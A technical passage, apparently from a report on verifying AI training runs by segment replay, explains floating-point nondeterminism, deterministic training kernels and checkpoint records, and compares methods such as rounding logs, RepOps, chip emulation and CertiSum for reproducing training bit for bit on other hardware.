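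Non-invariance can change results enough to look like randomness. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied the batch size, the number of chips and the type of chip while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered test questions. The model always picked its most probable next token, so there was no deliberate randomness. Its accuracy still varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, because one different token early in a chain of reasoning can change the rest.

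Cankaya's result doesn't hold for all inference software, however. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when a language model on Nvidia's GH200 chips was rerun immediately in the same process, only 30% of positions matched bit for bit. The cause was the attention routine in cuDNN, another Nvidia library. Turning on the deterministic mode in PyTorch, the framework in use, didn't help, but disabling the cuDNN routine did. Reruns then matched at every position, including on other machines, with no loss of speed when generating text. A prover would therefore have to test its actual software rather than rely on a framework's deterministic setting.

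Removing nondeterminism does not remove non-invariance, so results can still change with the hardware or the order of the data. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software version, the same seed and the framework's deterministic settings, and the runs still diverged. Zhuang and colleagues trained small image classifiers on Google's TPUs, which are deterministic by design, and put all 50,000 training images into one batch. Shuffling the images within the batch still changed the trained models, because it changed the order in which the gradients were summed, although the sum would be the same in exact arithmetic.

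### Why the backward pass is harder

Inference consists only of forward passes, in which a single group of threads can usually compute a whole sum. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster deterministic training, notes that attention and normalisation normally work this way, which fixes the order of addition. Operations that treat each number separately have no sum to reorder. Large matrix multiplications could vary between runs if they used split-K, which divides each sum among several groups of threads, but the big batches of language model training generally provide enough parallel work without it.

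A weight acts on every token in the batch, so its gradient in the backward pass is a sum over all of those tokens. The threads that handle the tokens are spread over the whole chip, and atomic additions are a convenient way to add up their results.

Attention is the best-documented case. For each position in the text, an attention layer compares a query vector with the key vectors of other positions and uses the results to mix their value vectors. FlashAttention, a widely used set of attention kernels, splits the backward pass into blocks of keys and values. Each of the chip's processors (a modern data-centre GPU has more than a hundred) takes one block and adds up the gradients for those keys and values locally. But a query's gradient needs a contribution from every block of keys the query was compared with, so the processors have to combine their results. By default they do this with atomic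 additions, in whatever order they finish.

Qiang and colleagues measured the effect on Nvidia's H800 chips by running the same backward pass ten times on the same inputs. The largest deviation in any entry of the gradient averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every position could attend to every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ with the causal masking that language models use, where a position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The deterministic version of the kernel gave a deviation of exactly zero in both cases.

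Other operations have the same problem. Cankaya points out that some kernels for the backward pass of normalisation layers use atomic additions for the weight gradients. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports on a small graph neural network whose only nondeterministic operation added rows of numbers into a shared table. This alone made the trained models differ, and training seemed to contribute more of the variation than inference did. A language model does something similar when it computes gradients for its table of token vectors, since a common word occurs many times in a batch and every occurrence adds to the same row.

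After the backward pass, chips that worked on different parts of the batch add their gradients together. This is another long sum, now across machines, and its order can depend on timing or on how the job was laid out. If a machine fails and the run restarts on a different number of chips, the layout changes partway through training.

Training doesn't have to be nondeterministic. Each of these atomic additions has a deterministic alternative, and Cankaya writes that frontier developers already prefer these alternatives, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its V4 model. But his measurements cover only inference, so they can't show that a given training run is free of atomics.

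### How the last bit becomes a different model

Suppose two runs are identical up to some step, where one weight differs in its last bit. The next forward pass uses that weight to process every token, which slightly changes the values in all later layers. This changes the loss and the gradients for nearly all the weights. Within a few steps, differences can appear throughout the model.

Whether they then grow depends on the shape of the loss. With the simplest optimiser, and looking at a single direction, a small difference $\delta_t$ between the two runs changes roughly as

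$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta h)\,\delta_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along that direction. If the loss curves gently upwards, the factor is below 1 and the runs move closer together. If it curves downwards, the factor is above 1. A factor of 1.01 doesn't sound like much, but over a thousand steps it multiplies the difference by about 21,000. Nondeterministic kernels also add new differences at every step.

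The Adam optimiser can enlarge a difference much faster. It divides the average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size, so a weight with a very small gradient can still move a long way. On Adam's first step, with its usual settings, gradients of +10⁻⁶ and −10⁻⁶ move a weight in opposite directions, each by almost the full learning rate. Rounding can easily change the sign of a gradient that small.

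*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes training runs in which every controllable source of randomness was the same. On CPUs, the trained models agreed on every prediction, but on GPUs, the weights diverged within 100 steps. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), Morin and Willetts found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs with the same seeds and 0.027 across runs with different seeds, so fixing the seeds removed only about a quarter of the spread.

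Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million weights, several times on Nvidia's V100 chips with all seeds fixed. Pairs of the resulting models gave different answers for 14.68% of the test images. When the researchers instead made the computation deterministic and varied the seeds, pairs disagreed on 14.89%. Rounding alone separated the models almost as much as new starting weights and reshuffled data did. But accuracy stayed at 76.6%, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points, so a verifier couldn't detect a divergence like this by comparing test scores.

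A last-bit difference can have as much effect as a new seed. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen found this pattern for all the sources of variation they studied and attributed it to the instability of training itself. If training amplifies any difference until the models are about as far apart as two unrelated runs, the size of the original difference hardly matters. A later replication in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports this. After a slight change to one starting weight, pairs of short runs disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of predictions, and changes made later in training had less effect.

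Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined that timing more closely in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, disturbed one copy, and continued training both on identical data with no other noise. Early in training, disturbing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, meaning that averaging their weights gave a worse model than either copy. The effect faded quickly as training went on. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although more pre-training sometimes made a language model less stable again. The distance between the copies' weights didn't grow exponentially, so the formula above is a poor guide over a long run. Most of this evidence comes from small networks, so the weights of a frontier language model might separate at a different rate.

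The early instability matters less for replay because the verifier starts each segment from the prover's checkpoint rather than from the beginning of the run. Differences can grow only over one segment, and late in training they may stay small. This helps a verifier who accepts approximate matches, but not one who compares hashes, since even a tiny difference changes the hash.

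## Making a run repeat bit for bit on the same kind of hardware

The prover has to prepare for a bit-exact replay before training starts, because once a training step is over, nobody can recover the order in which a chip's threads finished. If the verifier has the same type of chips in the same arrangement, this preparation is mostly careful engineering with existing tools, and some large developers already do much of it to find bugs.

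### The procedure

The prover first fixes the randomness and the data order. Every source of random numbers needs a recorded seed. The data loader, the program that reads, shuffles and batches the text, must deliver the same batches in the same order no matter which of its parallel processes finishes first. Conveniently, the prover can compute each step's random numbers and batch directly from the seed and the step number, so that a verifier can replay steps 50,001 to 50,100 without working through the first 50,000.

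Some sources of randomness are easy to overlook. For example, DeepSeek rounds some gradients at random before sending them between chips, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its model. Each number is rounded up or down with a probability that depends on how close it is to the nearest values above and below it that the smaller format can represent. This halves the traffic for those gradients, but a replay also needs the seed for the rounding.

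The next step is to freeze the software: the driver, Nvidia's CUDA software, the mathematics and communication libraries, the framework and the attention kernels. The compiler also matters because it can rewrite a formula into one that is mathematically equal but rounds differently. DeepSeek's engineers therefore matched their compiler's rewriting rules to those of Nvidia's compiler, and they keep fast approximations of functions off by default.

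Then the prover chooses deterministic kernels. PyTorch has a single setting for this, but *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a debugging tool at the Chinese company ByteDance, describes such modes in mainstream frameworks as best-effort. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead configured the operations one by one, with a fixed algorithm for matrix multiplication and the deterministic version of the attention backward pass. The prover also has to turn off autotuning and fix the numeric modes, such as TF32, in which Nvidia's chips drop some digits of FP32 numbers before multiplying them. It can still use some forms of split-K. For one small matrix multiplication, DeepSeek has each group of threads write its partial sum to a separate place, and a second kernel adds the sums in a fixed order.

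Chips must also add their results together in a fixed order. Suppose four chips hold the partial sums $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. A ring passes a running total from chip to chip and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$, while a tree adds pairs and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. Either method is repeatable, but the two can round differently, and Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, may switch between them. Zhou and colleagues fix the algorithm, the protocol, the network layout and the grouping of gradients into messages. The grouping matters because, in a ring, different parts of a message start their sums at different chips.

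Each checkpoint the prover saves has to include everything that affects later steps. Besides the weights and Adam's two running averages, this means the optimiser's step count, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of every random number generator, and the data loader's position, including any text it has read but not yet used. The 810-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 405B mentioned earlier holds only 16-bit weights, but a checkpoint suitable for replay takes about 4.9 terabytes, or 12 bytes per weight, if the optimiser keeps the weights and both averages in FP32, as is common.

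Finally, the prover tests the setup by running the same stretch of training twice and comparing hashes of the weights and optimiser state after every step. One run should stop partway and resume from a checkpoint, preferably on other machines of the same type, because a replay will also start from a checkpoint on other machines. The hashes should cover only data that affect training. When Zhou and colleagues first applied their tool to a new model or type of hardware, engineers typically found 2 to 10 harmless differences, for example in unused padding or scratch memory.

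A short test can miss rare faults. One ByteDance run went wrong after more than 3,000 steps because of a timing bug in PyTorch's backward pass for the table of token vectors. The bug had been in PyTorch for seven years and corrupted a few rows of the table, and only when rare patterns of tokens appeared. Suppose such a bug changes the weights once in 3,000 steps on average. Running 100 steps twice has about a 3% chance of exposing it, and raising that chance to 90% takes about 6,900 steps. If the prover doesn't find the bug, a segment of 1,000 steps has about a 28% chance of failing its replay even though the prover is honest.

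### What determinism costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of making training repeat bit for bit by training Llama 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on eight H100 chips in one machine. They split the work using fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each chip processes different text and permanently stores only a slice of the weights, fetching the other slices as needed.

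| Sequence length in tokens | Time per step, ordinary | Time per step, deterministic | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the overhead came from the attention backward pass. Fixing the matrix multiplication algorithms added about 0.8%, and fixing the communication order added almost nothing. Attention's share of the work grows with sequence length, which is why the overhead rises down the table. Frontier developers also train on sequences much longer than 8,192 tokens, at least in later stages, and these measurements don't cover those lengths.

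The figures come from a preprint that proposes a verification scheme, and they cover one small model on one machine. The preprint applies the same range to a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B and estimates a cost of $1.6–8.2 million. This is a large extrapolation because that model trained on about 2,000 times as many chips. OPEN-1B's fivefold increase also shows how much the cost depends on the setup.

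### A deterministic backward pass for attention

Each processor on the chip has its own block of keys and values and works through the blocks of queries. Several methods can fix the order in which the processors add to a query block's gradient. The processors can take turns, or each can write its contributions to its own area of memory for the chip to add up in order afterwards. DeepSeek uses the second method, which takes extra memory. A third method is to compute the query gradients in a separate pass, which means reading the keys and values twice.

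FlashAttention-3, a version of the FlashAttention kernels for recent Nvidia chips, makes the processors take turns adding their contributions for each query block, with processor 1 first, then processor 2, and so on. Qiang and colleagues found that this can reduce the throughput of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9%. Much of the loss comes from processors waiting. If they all start with query block 1, they finish computing at about the same time, and the last one has to wait for all the others to add their results.

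DASH, a method from Qiang and colleagues, reorders the work so that fewer processors have to wait. With four processors and four query blocks, for instance, each processor starts on the block with its own number and then cycles through the rest, so processor 3 takes the blocks in the order 3, 4, 1, 2. At any moment each processor is working on a different query block, so they don't compete to add to the same gradient. The additions to query block 1's gradient always come from processors 1, 4, 3 and 2, in that order.

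Causal masking makes the work uneven. The first block of keys interacts with all $n$ query blocks, the second with $n-1$, and the last with only one. Let $c$ be the time to compute one pair of blocks and $r$ the time to add the result to the gradient. Attention layers have several independent parts, called heads. In a simplified model, with $n$ processors and $m$ heads, FlashAttention-3's deterministic schedule takes about

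$$T_{\text{FA3}} \approx mn(c+r) + (n-1)r$$

There are only $n(n+1)/2$ pairs of blocks per head, however, so if the processors shared them evenly without waiting, the time would be

$$T_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{m(n+1)(c+r)}{2}$$

which is nearly half as long when $n$ is large. DASH has two schedules for approaching this. One gives each processor a long job and a short one. The other works through the query blocks in reverse, so that processors with short jobs finish early and start on the next head.

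On Nvidia's H800 chips, the gain was smaller than expected from the model. DASH made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. For a whole language-model layer, including the forward pass, the gain was 2–10%, with an average of about 5% across the models tested. With full attention and sequences of 16,384 tokens, DASH was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3's own deterministic mode because signalling between processors took too long. The balanced schedule also did worse than the reversed one when the heads were large, because it needed more of the chip's fastest memory than was available.

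All these gains are relative to the existing deterministic kernel. If the largest loss and the largest gain applied to the same case, throughput would still be about 20% below that of the ordinary kernel. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance made the measurements themselves, but they have published the code, so others can repeat the tests. They also write that the average 5% gain matches ByteDance's internal experience on thousands of chips, but outsiders can't check this.

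DASH and FlashAttention-3's built-in deterministic mode are both deterministic, but they add numbers in different orders, so their results may not match bit for bit. A verifier therefore needs to know which one the prover used.

### Large sums between chips in one machine

Developers of frontier models usually divide the work in several ways at once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested or considered the main ones:

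| Way of dividing the work | What the chips exchange | Effect of requiring determinism |
|---|---|---|
| FSDP | Slices of the weights, and sums of gradients | Almost no loss of speed |
| Pipeline parallelism: each chip holds different layers | Values on their way from one layer to another, with nothing to add up | None expected, since the schedule is fixed |
| Expert parallelism: chips hold different specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens on their way to and from those parts | Already deterministic at every size tested |
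| Tensor parallelism: several chips share one matrix multiplication | Partial results that the chips must add together in every layer | Large loss of bandwidth for big messages within a machine |

Tensor parallelism is the difficult case. It uses an all-reduce after the shared matrix multiplications in every layer, usually among eight chips in the same machine. With NCCL's fast method, in which the switch connecting the chips does the adding, results were not repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes. Two other settings gave repeatable results, but one lost 64% of the bandwidth, so each transfer took about 2.8 times as long, and the other lost 89%, so each took about nine times as long. The authors consider the second unusable.

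The effect on total training time is uncertain. The preprint estimates the effect of the slower transfers at 6–10% but later argues that it is probably small, because chips can compute while they communicate. Its example is a 100-megabyte message, which would take 0.6 milliseconds at the reduced speed, but a message that size is below the 128-megabyte limit and wouldn't need the slower setting. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, the message is about 67 megabytes if the group of chips handles 2,048 tokens at a time and about 268 megabytes if it handles 8,192. Developers could therefore sometimes avoid the slower setting by splitting the work into smaller pieces, though these may run less efficiently.

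The authors suggest a custom all-reduce for tensor parallelism. The same eight chips exchange messages of the same size at every step, so a programmer could fix the order of additions in the code. The authors think this could run as fast as an ordinary all-reduce, but they haven't built it.

They also tested all-reduce between two machines and found it deterministic with the default settings for messages of 32 to 1,024 megabytes. This is encouraging, but the test may be weak. If each machine first combined its own chips' results, only two numbers remained to be added, and $a+b$ always equals $b+a$ even with rounding. Large clusters can add their results in many more orders.

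### Evidence from large developers

Google reported in 2022 that the training of PaLM, a very large model, was bitwise reproducible. According to Zhou and colleagues, engineers designed the training system so that resuming from any checkpoint gave identical bits, which required tight control over the entire hardware and software stack. Segment replay needs exactly this property, but outsiders could not test Google's claim because Google did not release the weights or the training data.

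*DeepSeek-V4* is more recent and gives more technical detail. DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's matrix multiplication library throughout, removed atomic additions from the attention backward pass, and fixed the order in which chips combine results in the backward pass of the model's mixture-of-experts layers. To get matching bits across pre-training, later training and inference, it also made the kernels batch-invariant, so that a token's result does not depend on its position in the batch. The report calls the overhead "minimal", but its section on these kernels includes no overhead figure or replay test. Confirming that a whole training run repeats bit for bit would require DeepSeek's data and cluster settings.

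ByteDance provides the best evidence of how determinism works in daily use. Its tool OpGuard runs a suspect training job and a reference job, records a short fingerprint of each major operation's inputs and outputs, and finds the first place where the fingerprints differ. In the run with the PyTorch bug, the loss matched a correct run's exactly at step 3,080 and differed by about 0.00001 at step 3,081. Engineers had spent five days on the problem. They estimated that locating the cause with OpGuard took 15 minutes.

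Zhou and colleagues report that OpGuard helped to diagnose 20 faults in ByteDance's training over eight months, on jobs with up to 512 accelerators. Without the determinism settings, and with small numerical differences ignored, it pinpointed only 10 of the 20 faults at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and 7 at 10⁻³. Most of these results depend on ByteDance's internal records and its engineers' estimates of time saved. The researchers also tested OpGuard on ten faults from public software, where outsiders can repeat the work, and it located the first wrong operation in eight.

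These companies have commercial reasons to want repeatable training, since it makes expensive failures easier to diagnose. A rule requiring it would therefore extend existing practice, though the extension may be considerable. Zhou and colleagues say they do not try to make every run fully deterministic, because this can severely slow production work. A debugging team can also choose which stretch of a run to repeat, while a prover has to be ready for a check on any segment. The fingerprints Zhou and colleagues use are also unsuitable for verification. They combine the data with XOR, so swapping two rows of a matrix leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and a verifier would need a cryptographic hash instead.

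### What breaks repeatability in practice

Chips fail during long runs. If a machine with eight chips fails in a 1,024-chip cluster and training continues on the remaining 1,016, the batch is divided differently, which changes the partial sums of the gradients. The simplest solution is to keep spare machines of the same type and preserve the original arrangement. If the prover has no spares, it can save a checkpoint, start a new segment and record the new arrangement.

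A restart can also reveal a mistake in the saved state. One of the ByteDance faults came from a resumed job that overwrote the optimiser's step count. Adam uses this count to correct its averages early in training, so a wrong value changes the size of the updates. In another case, two runs gave different results because NCCL had arranged the network differently and so added the gradients in a different order.

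Library updates are another problem, since a run that lasts months may need security patches or bug fixes. Zhou and colleagues warn that a single library upgrade or kernel change can break determinism across a fleet. Some updates are harmless. In Cankaya's inference tests, minor firmware differences did not change the results. But a prover can't safely assume that an update is harmless in training, so it should install updates only at segment boundaries and keep the old software for replays.

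Engineers also intervene by hand. When the loss suddenly rises, they may go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some batches or reduce the learning rate. The run can still be replayed exactly if the transcript records each change and the step at which it took effect. The prover should also record any steps that it later discarded, since those used compute too.

Faulty hardware is harder to deal with, because some chips occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error. Zhou and colleagues found 21 such machines that had passed the manufacturers' health checks. If one of them corrupts a gradient, the error becomes part of the saved weights, and a verifier with healthy chips cannot reproduce that segment. Later segments will still match, because their replays start from checkpoints that already contain the error. A prover can protect itself by replaying some of its own segments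 during training, while it can still identify the faulty machine and repeat the work.

### What the prover has to record

The list below combines the training specification of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the settings that Zhou and colleagues control, and the practical problems above. The prover can commit to most of these items before training, but has to commit to checkpoints and unplanned changes as they happen.

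| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Initial weights, and the seed or earlier model they came from |
| Checkpoints | Weights and optimiser state at full precision, step count, position in the learning-rate schedule, and a hash of each checkpoint |
| Data | Dataset, exact order of batches, and the data loader's position and unused text at each checkpoint |
| Randomness | Seeds and generator states for every source, including dropout and any random rounding |
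| Software | Training code, compiler, driver, firmware and library versions, and all configuration settings |
| Arithmetic | Number formats, rounding rules, the kernel chosen for each operation, and the order of additions in attention |
| Communication | NCCL algorithm, protocol and number of channels, network layout, grouping of gradients into messages, and order of additions |
| Hardware and division of work | Chip model, number of chips, which parts of the model and batch each chip handles, and how it splits its share into smaller pieces |
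| Changes during the run | Failures, restarts, updates, skipped batches, altered settings and discarded steps, each with its step number |

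## Replaying on different chips or on fewer of them

A verifier with the prover's complete record can still fail to reproduce the weights if it uses different chips. Determinism settings make results repeatable on one type of chip, but they don't ensure the same results on another. This will be a common problem, because a regulator is unlikely to own 16,384 H100s, and a treaty partner may only have an older generation or chips made in its own country.

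Some different chips produce identical results. Cankaya ran the same prompt through a 7-billion-parameter model on seven Nvidia products. The results from two versions of the A100 matched in every bit. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 also all matched each other. But the A100, A40, L40S and H100 all gave different results, even though Nvidia sells the A100 and A40 as the same generation. A verifier with H200s could perhaps replay a run from H100s, but this test covered only forward passes.

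Developers who train on more than one type of chip can usually accept results that agree only approximately. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 language models, compares training on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) with training on another kind. The losses differed by less than one-thousandth on average. The developers considered this harmless, but the hashes of the weights would not match.

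Even the random numbers can differ between chips. Srivastava and colleagues gave PyTorch the same seed on five types of Nvidia chip and got identical numbers only when they asked for 40,960 or fewer at a time, so they drew larger sets in pieces.

Rounding is harder to deal with. Researchers have tried three main remedies: the prover records how it rounded, both parties add numbers in an agreed order, or the verifier imitates the prover's chip in software.

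### Recording how the prover rounded

Two chips' results usually differ only in the last few digits, so Srivastava and colleagues have both parties compute each layer in FP64, a 64-bit format, and then round the results to FP32. This removes nearly all the differences, but a difference remains when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

Suppose both parties round to one decimal place. The prover's chip computes 2.4501 and the verifier's computes 2.4499. The prover rounds up to 2.5 and the verifier rounds down to 2.4, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes a difference of 0.1. To prevent this, the prover logs that it rounded up. The verifier sees that it would have rounded down, follows the log instead, and also gets 2.5.

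However, the verifier can't always copy the prover's rounding direction. If the prover gets 2.4001 and the verifier gets 2.3999, both should end at 2.4, but the prover has to round down and the verifier has to round up. If the verifier copied "down", it would get 2.3. The prover therefore logs "ignore" when its result is already very close to the rounded value. A suitable cut-off here would be 0.025, a quarter of the 0.1 gap between neighbouring rounded values.

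The researchers tested the method on three types of Nvidia chip: the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50 from random weights on 50,000 small images, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Every pair of chip types produced identical weights.

The method made training take 1.2–1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the verifier. The baseline was the same program without rounding or disk writes, so these figures may leave out the slowdown from FP64 itself. That slowdown would be large for a frontier developer, since an H100's peak speed in FP64 is about a fifteenth of its peak 16-bit speed.

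The logs also take up a lot of space. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in a byte. After compression, one training step needed 91–96 megabytes for ResNet-50 and 18–20 megabytes for GPT-2. But the GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, logs for the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 550,000 terabytes, and the real figure would be much higher because a larger model computes more values per token. A prover whose training is deterministic on its own chips could instead rerun the segments that the verifier picks and log only those, though this variation on the method is untested.

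Almost all of the log was unnecessary. The verifier needed only about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50, out of 456 million entries, and about 21 for GPT-2, out of 92 million. When the researchers rounded off six more bits, the verifier needed no corrections, and the models' accuracy did not change. Coarser rounding still can't guarantee a match, because a value can fall next to a rounding boundary.

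A dishonest prover could try to exploit the log by choosing the rounding directions that suit it. With $n$ values near a boundary, it could pick from up to $2^n$ models, but they would all be very similar. In the researchers' tests, changing the chip type moved the final weights by a distance of about 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by about 133. The prover could therefore do little to hide a different training run by manipulating the log.

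### Adding in the same order everywhere

Another remedy is to prevent the differences. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which also covers how to settle disputes between parties whose results differ, describes a software library called RepOps. It comes from Gensyn, a company building a network in which customers can use computers they don't trust. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps lets the chip compute the entries of the result in any order and in parallel, but always adds each entry's terms from first to last.

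For example, a chip that adds 16,777,216, 1 and 1 from left to right in FP32 gets 16,777,216, because rounding loses each 1 in turn. A chip that adds the two 1s first gets 16,777,218, which is correct. With RepOps, both chips return 16,777,216. This is slightly wrong, but a replay needs the results to match.

The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the chip. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. The largest model tested was Llama 8B, which the researchers didn't train in full but fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning took 126% longer on an A100, and inference took 98% longer. All of these tests used FP32 on a single chip.

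Frontier developers mostly use faster formats, for which the slowdown is greater. *OPEN-1B*, also from Gensyn, reports that the library's BF16 kernels trained its model 12.2 times more slowly than ordinary PyTorch on one machine with eight H100s. Switching to 8-bit integers reduced this to 6.8 times. Integer addition involves no rounding, so the chip can use its tensor cores without affecting the result. With six machines, the gap was 5.2 times, partly because the ordinary version lost more time to the slow network between them. After 400 billion tokens, the loss had also drifted about 0.2 from that of a comparable BF16 run.

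A fixed order isn't enough to make chips from different manufacturers give the same results. Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every chip do the same. Manufacturers' random number generators also differ, so RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. As a result, a verifier can replay a step of OPEN-1B on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. However, the library is proprietary, and a treaty verifier would probably want to inspect it before relying on it.

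### Imitating the prover's chip

With emulation, the prover can run its normal software at full speed, and the verifier does the extra work. The verifier uses an ordinary processor to run a program that reproduces each rounding the prover's chip made.

Badash and colleagues tested how Nvidia's tensor cores round by feeding them carefully chosen matrices. One test gives the chip a group of products that cancel out, along with some much smaller numbers. If the result is the same as when the group consists of zeros, the chip must add up that group separately. The tests confirmed that Ampere chips, such as the A100, add eight products at a time. They also showed that Hopper chips add all sixteen of an instruction's products at once and keep one more bit.

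Suppose the first two products are $2^{30}$ and $-2^{30}$, the ninth is 1, and the rest are zero. An Ampere chip adds the first eight, gets 0, and then adds the 1:

$$(2^{30} - 2^{30}) + 1 = 1$$

A Hopper chip lines up all sixteen products with the largest, $2^{30}$, and drops anything below about 32. That includes the 1, so the result is 0. An emulator can return either answer, depending on which chip's rules it applies.

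The emulator, Hawkeye, matched the chips' results bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices and on full multiplications of 4096 × 4096 matrices. Each large multiplication took 41–53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. An H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take about a third of a millisecond. Badash and colleagues write that a verifier using Hawkeye needs to know only which type of chip the prover used. But they compared Hawkeye with kernels they had written themselves, and Nvidia's libraries can arrange long sums differently, so to check a real model the verifier would also have to know which kernel ran.

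Cankaya's emulator handles this by cataloguing which kernel Nvidia's cuBLAS library chooses for each matrix shape. It also reproduces the chip's approximate functions, in one case by looking up the answer in a 4-gigabyte table of every possible input, and some of the compiler's shortcuts. Cankaya tested it on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters:

- In a feed-forward block, which contains a layer's matrix multiplications outside attention, the emulator had zero differences from the A100, L40, L40S and H100.
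- In an attention block on an A100, it had zero differences in about 71 million values, with a text of 4,000 tokens.
- It also matched a full forward pass through all 36 layers on an A100, for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

The emulator failed in one case. For a 100-token text on an H100, cuBLAS selected a proprietary kernel that Cankaya hadn't modelled, and 37.9% of the results of one matrix multiplication differed.

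To reproduce inference this way, the verifier needs the prover to record five things: the type of chip, the exact weights in the format the prover used, how the work was divided between chips, the software versions and any custom kernels, and the batch size at every forward pass. If the prover reads prompts and writes answers in the same pass, it also has to record which sequences were prompts being read, which were answers being written, and how long each sequence was. Most of these stay fixed for long periods, so the record is small.

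It is unclear how much computing power emulation would need at scale. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 30 server processors a day. This estimate assumes, without a measurement, that emulation is ten times slower than ordinary arithmetic. Hawkeye's measured speed per processor is nearly 600 times lower than the estimate assumes. Part of the gap arises because Cankaya assumes a 192-core server processor and Badash and colleagues had not optimised Hawkeye.

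Training would take far more computation. One step on 16 million tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. Emulating it would take one server processor about nine months at the speed Cankaya assumes, or one M4 Pro more than 400 years at Hawkeye's speed. A verifier would need hundreds of servers to replay even a few steps in a reasonable time, unless it ran the emulation on accelerators.

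### The backward pass

Neither Badash and colleagues nor Cankaya emulated a full backward pass, so neither showed that a verifier could check a training step this way. Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, and Cankaya limited his work to inference. The multiplications in the backward pass use the same tensor cores, so much of the work should apply there too. An emulator would still have to model the backward kernels for attention and normalisation, as well as the sums of gradients between chips. If any of these used atomic additions, the emulator could not predict the result.

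Later work has made the backward pass match on different chips, but it does so by changing how the prover trains instead of emulating the prover's usual arithmetic. OPEN-1B did this with RepOps. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that computes sums exactly, so the order of addition doesn't matter.

CertiSum works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and blocks of 32 numbers share a scale. If all the scales are equal, every product is a whole number of quarters (in units of that scale), and the largest is 6 × 6 = 36, or 144 quarters. A sum of 4,096 products can never exceed 589,824 quarters. FP32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so no addition needs rounding, and adding the products in any order gives the same answer.

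When the scales vary a lot, the sum may not fit. CertiSum checks for this with little computation, using statistics it collects while converting numbers to 4 bits. If it can't confirm that the fast result was exact, it recomputes the result with a slower exact method. In the researchers' tests, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results fitted. But CertiSum uses the exact method from the start for attention and nearly all weight gradients, which make up 46–68% of the arithmetic in a training step, because the check rarely succeeds for them.

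Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps and got identical bits on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200. For models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on the AMD chip, exactness added 12–61% to the time per step with larger inputs and 15–77% with smaller ones. This is much less overhead than OPEN-1B's method adds, but it only works if the prover trains in MXFP4 with these kernels. It has also been tested over far fewer steps than OPEN-1B's method, which was used for a training run of tens of thousands.

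| Method | Who bears the cost | What the prover must record, besides data, seeds and settings | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Both parties, plus storage for the prover | Rounding directions for every layer's results | Training, up to 117 million parameters, on one chip |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues; *OPEN-1B*) | Both parties, on every step | Division of work and order of sums between chips | Training, up to a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 chips; LoRA fine-tuning and inference with 8 billion |
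| Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues) | Verifier | Chip type, and in practice the kernel | A single operation, matrix multiplication |
| Cankaya's emulator (Cankaya) | Verifier | The five inference records | Inference, with a 4-billion-parameter model |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Both parties, on every step | Nothing about chip type or order of sums | Training, 200 steps with 8 billion parameters |

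### Replaying with fewer chips

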